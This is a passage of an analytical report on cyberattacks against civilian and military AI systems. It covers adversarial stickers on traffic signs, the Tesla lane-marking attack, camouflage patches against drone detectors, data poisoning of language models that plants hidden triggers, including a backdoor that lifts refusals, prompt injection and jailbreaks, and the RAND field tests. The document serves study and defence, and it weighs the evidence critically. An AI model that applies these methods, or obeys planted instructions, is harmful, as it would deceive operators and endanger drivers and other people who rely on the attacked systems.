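# Cyberattacks on AI systems, civilian and military, and the evidence that they occur

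## What counts as a cyberattack on an AI system

A cyberattack on an AI system is a deliberate act against any part of a system built around a trained model. The model is a file of numbers that a computer has fitted to many examples so that the model can label a photograph, flag a suspicious payment or continue a text. The system also includes the data used to build the model, the software and hardware that run it, the suppliers of all these, and any tools the model can operate. Some attacks exploit the way models learn from data and have no close parallel in older computing. Others are the break-ins and outages that have affected computer networks for decades, which also work on AI systems because they are software too.

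Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on the learning itself, is older than the present boom in AI. In 2004 researchers showed that altered messages could get past trained spam filters, and in 2006 others found a way to corrupt programs that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. The field's common vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current edition of NIST's taxonomy.

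Researchers classify attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's aim. An integrity attack makes the system give wrong answers, an availability attack keeps users from relying on it, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its data. For generative models, which produce text or images, researchers add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the output. They also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the answers.

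### The parts of a drone and the attacks that fit them

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone films a road and marks each vehicle as a car, a truck or a tank. Its developers trained the recognition model on labelled aerial photographs, compressed it to fit a small onboard computer, and linked the aircraft by radio to an operator on the ground.

An enemy who can get access to the photographs before training can attempt data poisoning, which NIST defines as controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Crude poisoning makes the model worse in general, so the developers have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to find. For example, the enemy adds a white square to some of the tank photographs and labels them "truck". The trained model then recognises ordinary tanks correctly but mistakes a tank with a white square on its roof for a truck. This is difficult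 because the attacker has to control both some of the training data and what the camera later sees. But the photographs may be accessible for mundane reasons. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter's 2019 policy report for the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, points out that labelling is slow work which armed forces may hand to outside firms. Comiter also expected them to share expensive datasets widely, so that a single compromise would affect every system trained on the same pictures.

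An attacker who steals a finished model can work out at leisure which patterns fool it. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs and infers from the outputs how the model works. NIST's definition covers details of the model's architecture and parameters, but this report uses the term more broadly, for any copying of a model's abilities through queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that queries cannot produce an exact copy and that even a functionally equivalent one would take a prohibitive amount of computation, so the attacker can get only an approximation. An enemy cannot query a drone in flight, but Comiter worries that forces will routinely lose drones in combat with the model stored on board, which would give the enemy the file itself.

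The onboard computer, the ground station and the developers' servers all run ordinary software, which an attacker can enter through an unpatched flaw or a stolen password. NIST's taxonomy leaves such intrusions to traditional cybersecurity. This report counts them as cyberattacks on an AI system whenever the intruder enters part of that system, because excluding them would omit much of what an attacker could do. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) argues that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks, assuming that the attacker has access. An intruder in the drone's software could slow the recogniser down, flood the operator with false detections, or replace the model file with an altered one. NIST calls direct tampering with the model "model poisoning".

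In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the same places indirectly, by compromising software, data or parts that the target gets from others. AI systems depend on other people's code, as other software does, and also on data that others collected and models that others trained. Attackers can even exploit the step that compressed the drone's model. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which compressing a model triggers the malicious behaviour.

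Evasion happens after training, when an attacker alters an input, such as the scene in front of a camera, so that the model produces the wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a digital image, the change can be too small for a person to see. On a real truck, it might be a pattern printed on the tarpaulin, and the pattern must still work when the distance, angle and light change and when the camera loses detail. Evasion looks very unlike the usual idea of hacking because the attacker needs no password and doesn't break into anything.

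An attacker can also make the drone useless by delaying or blocking its output. Denial of service, which NIST classes as an availability breakdown, is deliberate interference that keeps others from accessing a system reliably and on time, for example by flooding the drone's ground station with traffic. Machine learning systems are also vulnerable to a variant called the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker chooses inputs that make the model compute for longer and draw more power. This could be a serious problem for a battery-powered aircraft.

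The operator comes last. Suppose a language model condenses the drone's detections, captured documents and local news into a briefing. The system is then open to prompt injection, which uses text that is supposed to be data but that the model treats as an instruction. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in a web page or document that the model will later read. A sentence planted in a local news site might then lead the briefing to omit a convoy. If the language model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, planted text can lead to actions as well as false summaries. The image recogniser takes no written instructions, so this attack does not work on it. Operators can also be targets.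 Comiter lists loss of faith among the attacker's possible aims, since enough false alarms can lead operators to switch the system off.

### Borders with AI-enabled attacks, electronic warfare and camouflage

This report covers attacks that target AI systems, whatever tools the attacker uses, whereas news reports often use "AI cyberattack" for attacks carried out with the help of AI. A criminal who has a chatbot write a fraudulent email is attacking the recipient, so that case is excluded, but a tester who uses one model to search for inputs that make another misbehave is attacking an AI system. An AI system can also be both target and tool. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that instructs any AI mail assistant reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. Each hijacked assistant is a victim of prompt injection and the means of the next attack, but the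 case counts here only because the assistant is a victim.

A jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around a model's refusals, also counts as a cyberattack. The user deliberately defeats a safeguard, even if they are only curious and nothing in the system breaks.

This report leaves out electronic warfare, which means jamming or faking radio and navigation signals, with two exceptions. An enemy who jams a drone's radio link or feeds it false satellite positions may well make it crash, but does so without fooling its model or entering its software. A signal that lets the attacker into the software does count, as an intrusion, and so does a signal shaped to make a trained model misclassify what its radar shows, as evasion. NIST treats radar, laser and infrared pictures as images like any others. Comiter compares offensive attacks on enemy AI to radar jamming. Both degrade an opponent's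 automated systems, though the methods have little in common.

Camouflage is harder to separate from evasion. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies set out inflatable tanks under General Patton, and German photographic reconnaissance took them for a real army. Comiter sees the same flaw in machine learning, but the inflatable tanks fooled people. A net that hides a tank from everyone is camouflage, even if a drone's model also misses the tank. It becomes evasion when someone intends it to fool a trained model. Evasion need not involve any mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, count the wigs and masks that fraudsters wore in front of a face recognition service among real evasion attacks. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, as with the tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Unless someone has shown that a trained model was the target, a case is borderline and does not count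 as a recorded attack.

### Four levels of evidence

Writing on this subject tends to run together things of very different weight. Comiter cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and calls the crash a harbinger, because the failure looked exactly as an attack would have looked. Perhaps so, but he identifies no attacker. Four levels keep such cases apart:

1. Known weakness: analysis or a laboratory experiment shows that a model or program can fail in a particular way.
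2. Authorised test: people with permission exploit a weakness in a complete system, as the Pentagon's testers do with its own weapons.
3. Use in the wild: a real adversary attacks a system in use, whether or not the attack succeeds.
4. Established effect: a published investigation traces what an attack did and how.

NIST makes a similar distinction between demonstrations and attacks in the wild. It describes how researchers got past the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, by training and studying an imitation of its model. Researchers also evaded an AI malware detector from another company, Cylance, with a single trick that worked on many samples. NIST notes that these were demonstrations and did not result in attacks in the wild. Such trials provide about as much evidence of cyberattacks as an authorised test does, because they involve a real product but no adversary.

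A higher level is evidence that more has happened, not that the danger is greater. A careful test can measure how often an attack succeeds, which a report from a war zone usually cannot do. Comiter argues that attacks on military AI would be difficult or impossible to detect in battle, partly because an enemy would save them for extremely important moments, and partly because a model under attack looks much like one that is performing badly. If he is right, published cases should be scarce, but they would be just as scarce if attacks were rare. His argument could therefore explain why there are few published cases, but it is not evidence that attacks occur.

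### The claim that AI systems are easy to penetrate

Comiter writes that a terrorist could use $1.50 worth of tape to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a green light. He reasons that models learn statistical patterns that work well on data like their training data but fail on variations they never saw, and an attacker can create unlimited variations. Because this weakness is not a mistake in the code, programmers cannot patch it as they would a bug.

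Comiter also argues that an attacker needs little access or skill. An attacker who has the model can compute the attack with textbook methods. One who has only the training data can build a copy of the model, and inputs that fool the copy will often fool the original. One who has neither can work from the answers of a public service or use trial and error. To show how little skill is needed, Comiter points to deepfakes, the synthetic videos that amateurs began to make in large numbers once someone had built a difficult technique into a simple app. Tools for attacking models already existed in 2019, and he thought that turning them into one-click software would be "a weekend project".

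Saltini (2024) extends the claim to armed forces in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. She writes of the "ease of execution" of such attacks and of barriers low enough that non-state groups could compromise military operations. Her standard for ease is that attacking a system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training it. That standard is generous, because the same is true of many things that are expensive to build. She also thinks adversaries are probably already targeting military AI. The operations she cites as support, including Russian interference in the 2016 US election and North Korean espionage and financial crime, show that these states conduct cyberattacks, but none of them is an attack on an AI system.

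When NIST announced the previous edition of its taxonomy in January 2024, co-author Alina Oprea called most of the attacks "fairly easy to mount" and said that an attacker who controls a few dozen training samples could poison a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that attack code has already spread widely, that defenders are struggling to keep up, and that some attacks need little or no access to the victim's network.

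In these statements, "easy" can mean that models are easy to fool for someone who controls their inputs or training data, or that the software around them is easy to break into. It can also suggest that real adversaries do one or the other, a claim that needs evidence from real incidents.

One of the three claims can be true without the others, as the deepfake comparison shows. Someone making a fake video has everything he needs on his own computer and can try again if the result looks wrong. Someone probing a public chatbot or an online image filter is in roughly the same position. But an enemy facing the drone gets no answers from its model and may never learn whether a painted tarpaulin worked. Comiter's solutions for that enemy are to capture an aircraft, steal a dataset or hack a server, and the last two are break-ins. So for closed military systems, the claim that models can be fooled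 depends heavily on the claim that attackers can get into the software, just as Smith and Ingram make their own judgement conditional on the attacker already having access. Even if both claims were true, it would not follow that anyone carries out such attacks. An enemy who can jam the drone's radio or shoot it down may see little reason to study its recognition model.

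## Laboratory attacks on image recognition and training data

The claim that models are easy to fool is based on fairly simple arithmetic. A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, x, which gives the brightness of each pixel from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker looks for a second list, d, to add to x. Every entry in d must be between -e and e, where e is small enough that x + d looks the same as x to a person. The attack succeeds if the model labels x correctly and x + d wrongly.

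### The arithmetic of a small change

The easiest model to analyse is a linear one. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a score, and labels the image "stop sign" if the score is above zero. To lower the score as far as the limit allows, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by e and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by e. Each change lowers the score by e times the size of the pixel's weight.

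Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels and the average absolute weight is 0.02, so the absolute weights add up to 200. If e is 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, the attacker can move the score by 0.01 × 200 = 2.0. This can lower a picture's score from 1.5 to -0.5, so the model no longer classifies it as a stop sign.

Each pixel moves the score by only 0.0002 on average, but the attack works because all 10,000 changes move it in the same direction. The effects of random speckle of the same strength would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.02, speckle typically shifts the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attack's effect. A model can therefore perform well on images with ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

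Real image recognisers are neural networks, which are not linear. But close to any given picture a network behaves roughly like a linear model, and an attacker who has the network can compute the slope of its output for each pixel and use the slopes as weights. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, start from a more patient version of the same idea, which searches for the d that minimises

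λ‖d‖ + J(f(x + d), y*)

Here f is the model and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J measures how far the model's output is from that label, ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a conspicuous change.

A sticker on a real object must also work as the camera moves, and the attacker can't edit the background. Eykholt and colleagues therefore confined the change to a patch of the object's surface and averaged J over many photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. They dropped the limit e, because a camera would miss a 1% change in brightness. The stickers are plainly visible, and the attacker relies on people mistaking them for graffiti.

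### Attacks without the weights

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't see the target's weights computes the change against a stand-in, another model that does the same job, and tries the result on the target. In the linear example, the attacker needs only the sign of each weight from the stand-in. Suppose again that every weight has a size of 0.02. If the stand-in's signs match the target's on 90% of the pixels, the other 10% of the changes push the wrong way and the score falls by 1.6 instead of 2.0, which is still enough for the attack to succeed. If the signs match on only 80%, the score falls by 1.2 and the attack fails. The attacker usually can't know in advance how many signs will match.

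*R-PGA* (2026) describes a method for designing camouflage that hides a car from detectors, the models that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The researchers computed the pattern against YOLOv3, an older detector, and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. In simulation, YOLOv3's score fell from 0.53 to 0.02. The pattern also worked on five other conventional detectors, which scored between 0.02 and 0.25. It worked much less well on two larger, more general models. DINO's score fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67.

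An attacker can instead query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs. If the linear model returns its score, the attacker can change one pixel slightly at a time and use the rise or fall in the score to find the signs of all the weights after about 10,000 queries. Search methods that change many pixels at once can need fewer queries. A system that returns only a label reveals less per query.

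### Stop signs, road stickers and a strip of tape

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers, one on 17 common American signs and the other on a German collection to which they added American stop signs. The classifiers were right on 91% and 95.7% of their ordinary test pictures. The researchers used full knowledge of the weights to design black and white stickers, put them on a real stop sign, and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The first classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time. It did the same in 84.8% of the frames sampled from phone video taken while driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour. The second classifier output the attackers' chosen answer in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. A different design, which looked like the words "LOVE" and "HATE", worked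 in two thirds of the stationary tests on the first classifier.

These rates depended partly on the researchers cropping each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With a looser, partly random crop, the classifiers gave the chosen wrong answer in 70% and 60% of cases, though they still misread the sign in some way at least 90% of the time. A car must also find the sign in the scene before it can read it. Another group, using data that Eykholt and colleagues had shared, raised this objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had targeted only classifiers, and that an improved version of their method did fool a YOLO detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) looks back on these exchanges and notes that attacks that work on digital images often fail on physical objects.

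Later experimenters tested cars on sale to the public. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road could make a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* put the number of stickers at three. *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, gives the detailed account of this work, which is a good example of a query attack. The team had no knowledge of the lane detection model in their Model S, so they reverse-engineered the car's software until they could insert altered camera images and read out the lanes the model detected. A search program then tried markings of different shapes and positions to find ones that a driver would hardly notice but the model would detect as a strong lane line.

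One attack used a white strip 1.5 metres long and 1 centimetre wide. On a real road, the car detected the strip as a lane at distances from 15 metres down to 3, most clearly at close range. Turning the strip by 15 or 30 degrees weakened the effect, while bright or dim light made little difference. The team then set the car to steer itself through a crossroads at about 40 kilometres per hour, and it followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. The team recorded this on video but gives no success rate over repeated drives.

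Tesla responded to the 2019 announcement by saying that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. Jing and colleagues calculate that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, while drivers need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected. This difference matters most for a driver who is relying on the system.

Tesla also wrote that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research. That research included breaking into the car's software and steering the car with a gamepad. Tesla says it had already fixed the flaw that the lab used to break in.

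Fortune (2020) reported in February that the security company McAfee had used altered speed-limit signs to fool the Mobileye camera system in two 2016 Teslas. McAfee's researchers first designed stickers to fool their own image classifier, then tried them on the cars, which read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers removed stickers one by one until only a two-inch strip of black tape was left, lengthening the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read 85. One version of the cruise control took its speed from the sign when the driver double-tapped a lever. With that version, the car began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached 85.

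The tape attack required no mathematics by then, which supports the view that some attacks take little skill. But McAfee's account gives no overall success rate, and a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear susceptible in limited tests. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time". It is also doubtful that anyone would have a motive for such an attack, since a person who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down.

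*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistent success against a commercial car without access to its model. Such results came from one or two vehicles each, so they didn't show how many others were vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each against two stand-in models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, stand-in, sign and car, with three drives for each. Two combinations, both against the stop-sign reader of the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

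Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only about 35% of drives. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fourth car showed no such memory and all six attacks on it also failed.

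### Vehicle and drone experiments from 2025 and 2026

In overhead footage, a vehicle may cover only a few pixels, and the camera's height and angle keep changing. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests of printed patches on cars, filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Woo and Lee credit the physical results to earlier work, so the flights may be older than the paper. The attackers knew everything about the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images of cars.

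They divided the detector's average confidence with the patch in place by its confidence without it. From 40 metres, a patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, in sun and shade and with the car parked or moving. From 60 metres, the figure was 21% in shade but 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. The detector misses a car when its confidence falls below the threshold its owner has set, so these figures are not miss rates.

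Strips laid on the ground around the car worked best when the researchers pasted them into digital pictures. In the physical tests they worked less well than the roof patch, and confidence stayed at 43% and 75%. The digital tests also included random patterns as a control. Average precision was 56% for uncovered cars, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with a computed one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but on this measure covering the roof with a random pattern was enough to cause 36 points of the 50-point drop.

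Distance also weakened patches in other tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision against a printed patch rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success after 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, but the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than a drone would normally be.

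Many vehicle tests use scale models. The *R-PGA* researchers put their camouflage on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. The average precision of the YOLOv3 detector fell from 0.91 to 0.28. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a 1:18 model photographed at varied angles and distances escaped detection in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. The success rate was lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success on printed models 18 centimetres long, but with so few test pictures that the figure means little.

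The viewing angle can help or hurt the attacker. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found in simulation that camouflage works better when the vehicle is seen from above, because a camera near the ground can see the uncovered tyres. That would favour someone hiding a vehicle from a drone. But *VFACamou* (2026), which develops patterned clothing to hide people from drones, reports that existing methods become less effective as altitude and viewpoint change.

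Lighting affects some patterns more than others. The *R-PGA* camouflage held the detector's score to 0.30 in strong light, 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light. GCAC, a rival design in the same test, did nearly as well in normal light, at 0.23, but in low light the detector's score rose to 0.82. The patch in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* was less effective in brighter light, and two existing defences removed its effect. An attacker who can't choose the weather or the time of day would have to plan for the worst of these results, and would also need to know which detector and defences the other side uses.

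### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning attacks a model during training. In the drone's backdoor, the white square is the trigger, the feature that sets off the wrong answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on all the examples, including the poisoned ones. The poisoned pictures pair the square with the label "truck", so the model learns to associate the two. The developer then tests the model on ordinary pictures, which have no square, and finds nothing wrong.

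A linear model helps show why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose one input is 1 when the square is present and 0 when it isn't. In clean pictures, the weight on that input is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the score, and training on those pictures doesn't correct it. Real networks share their weights among many features, so they don't separate the square from other features as neatly.

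*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an attack that used traffic cones as the trigger. Researchers poisoned the training data of a lane detection model so that the model identified the wrong lane when cones were present, and they tested the attack on physical vehicles.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text to poison it. This would make larger models harder to poison, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters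 (the numbers that training adjusts), and used more training text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each contained an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, a trigger phrase, and a few hundred randomly chosen word fragments.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. So the number needed is small and hardly depends on model size within this range, but it is higher than the few dozen samples Oprea mentioned when NIST announced its taxonomy.

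The behaviour tested, producing gibberish, was close to harmless. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

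They came closer to a harmful result with fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data.

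In all of these experiments, the attacker has access to the training data from the start. Souly and colleagues rely on earlier research which concluded that altering public web pages is a practical way to gain that access for the first stage of training. For fine-tuning, they suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply the examples, but acknowledge that it is less well studied whether this is feasible. An outsider would also have to guess which pages a developer will collect and which of those its filters will remove.

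It is also unclear who would want to use the backdoors tested so far. One kind makes a model produce gibberish when it receives a secret phrase, so an attacker who types the phrase disrupts only his own conversation. To harm others, he would have to get the phrase into text that their models process. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is more useful, but someone who wants such answers can first try a jailbreak, which requires no access to the training data.

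## Whether laboratory attacks would work in the field

Many of the laboratory successes depended on something the experimenters had arranged, such as a copy of the model or a camera a few metres away. An enemy has to obtain these things or manage without them. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined how hard that would be in a military conflict, in a study at the American research organisation RAND for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic research implies.

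### RAND's test with a Jeep and a drone

In RAND's scenario, American forces are looking for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can look at only a small share of this material, so AI models search it, another program combines their detections, and people check whatever the system finds. The enemy wants the models to miss the asset. RAND assumed that the enemy could cause this only by changing the objects or signals that the sensors record. It left out attacks that alter data inside American networks, because those require a break-in, and an intruder could then launch more destructive attacks.

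The team first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then changed every pixel slightly, much as in the linear example above. To represent an attacker who didn't have the model, they computed the changes on a stand-in model.

| What the attacker has | Target's accuracy under attack |
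|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score about 10%, so keeping the model secret gave very little protection. This fits poorly with the study's summary, which lists high knowledge requirements among the reasons such attacks are difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures were so uniform that the attacker's stand-in model closely resembled the target. An enemy who has never seen the target's sensor data would probably do worse, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose by only 2 points.

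The team ran into serious difficulties outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They computed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, printed them, and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. In the real footage, they worked only at low altitude, where they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

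A patch's width must grow in proportion to its distance from the camera to cover the same number of pixels. If a patch 1 metre wide just works at 100 feet, one would have to be 250 metres wide to work against the same camera at 25,000 feet. A longer lens reduces the width needed, but Zhang and colleagues still estimate that a patch against distant surveillance would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large to fit to a moving vehicle.

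They also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second, which is often enough to track it. This assumes that the detector's errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, because consecutive frames look almost the same, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer. Even so, occasional detections can defeat the attack, as they can with the cars that remember signs.

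The 100-foot limit also depends on the equipment. Woo and Lee's roof patches still had some effect from about 200 feet. Their detector was trained on overhead images of cars, whereas two of RAND's three detectors were not designed for desert scenes. Doubling the height could matter a great deal for a small drone following a road but makes almost no difference for an aircraft at 25,000 feet.

### Radar reflectors, static and other cheap methods

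Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path, so an enemy has to change the echoes to change the image. The RAND team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes about a foot wide that appear as bright spots. A detector trained on military vehicles had an average precision of 57%, which fell to 32% when the team put a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered elsewhere had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%. The bright spots would also attract attention, since analysts know that they usually come from man-made objects.

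A transmitter that adds false echoes could hide more. But it could also deceive human analysts, so the team saw no reason for an enemy to limit it to signals that fool only AI. Using it more broadly would be electronic warfare, whether or not the other side had a trained model. Some older ways of hiding from radar are impractical, however. The team judged radar-absorbing paint too expensive for ground vehicles, and a hill hides an object only from some directions.

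Only the speech experiment directly measured the advantage of simple methods over computed attacks, which add faint noise designed to mislead a model. A model that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on average. A computed attack reduced its accuracy to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which people couldn't hear, significantly reduced accuracy.

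This comparison puts the computed attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription. In RAND's test of transcription, the attack made a recording of "we plan on retreating" come out as "continue forward", though the recording sounded no different to a listener. The attack failed when the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. But other researchers had by then developed FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that succeeded over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues thought that attacks on speech models could be close to being useful in military operations.

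They call static noise and reduced sampling rates "nonadversarial" because nobody computes them from a model. But someone who lowers the sampling rate to defeat a speaker-recognition model is deliberately attacking it, with little effort. The speech results weaken the case for elaborate attacks but support the claim that models are easy to fool.

Hiding from several sensors at once is harder, because a printed patch has no effect on radar. But sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when the classification changes. A majority vote among the sensors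 would not have been a reliable fix, since two of the three sensor systems had failed to identify her correctly.

The study covers only hiding, and the team finished the research in August 2021. Later results on image models are mixed. The weak effect of the *R-PGA* camouflage on larger, more general detectors supports RAND's conclusion, while Woo and Lee's flights are evidence against it. Decoys might be easier than concealment, just as faking a sign is easier than hiding one, and enough false alarms could overwhelm the people who check them. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, though they note that defenders can use each decoy they discover for retraining.

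### How attackers evade filters in daily use

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers rarely compute gradients, the slopes used in the laboratory attacks, because simple tricks work. They drew on the experience of several internet companies, which face real attackers every day.

Researchers examined a commercial detector that uses image recognition to spot phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain, so that analysts would check them. Two of the researchers worked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name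 on 16. Many pages combined several tricks. Attackers can use all of these tricks without knowing anything about the model, and criminals had used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

The sample is biased towards this conclusion because it contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. A well-computed attack would make the detector confidently accept a phishing page, so the analysts would never see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a given page. Their evidence shows that simple evasion is common and sometimes works, but it can't show how rare sophisticated evasion is.

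Facebook's spam defences are one example of why laboratory methods are awkward to use in the field. Before a model examines a post's content, other layers look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different pictures to learn how the content model responds will probably trigger the check for automation. If Facebook blocks him, he can't tell which layer caught him. The same post may also get different responses at different times.

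In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. They had clear feedback, because each detector returned a score. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by querying them. After seeing how few queries the leading team had used, they switched to carefully chosen edits, and they submitted their last entry on day 42. A contestant working alone had finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries, researchers' usual measure of an attack's effort, is a poor guide to the time and expertise it takes.

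The authors also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% included experiments on real systems. So researchers have concentrated on images, which matter less to many of the companies under daily attack.

### The access that attackers have

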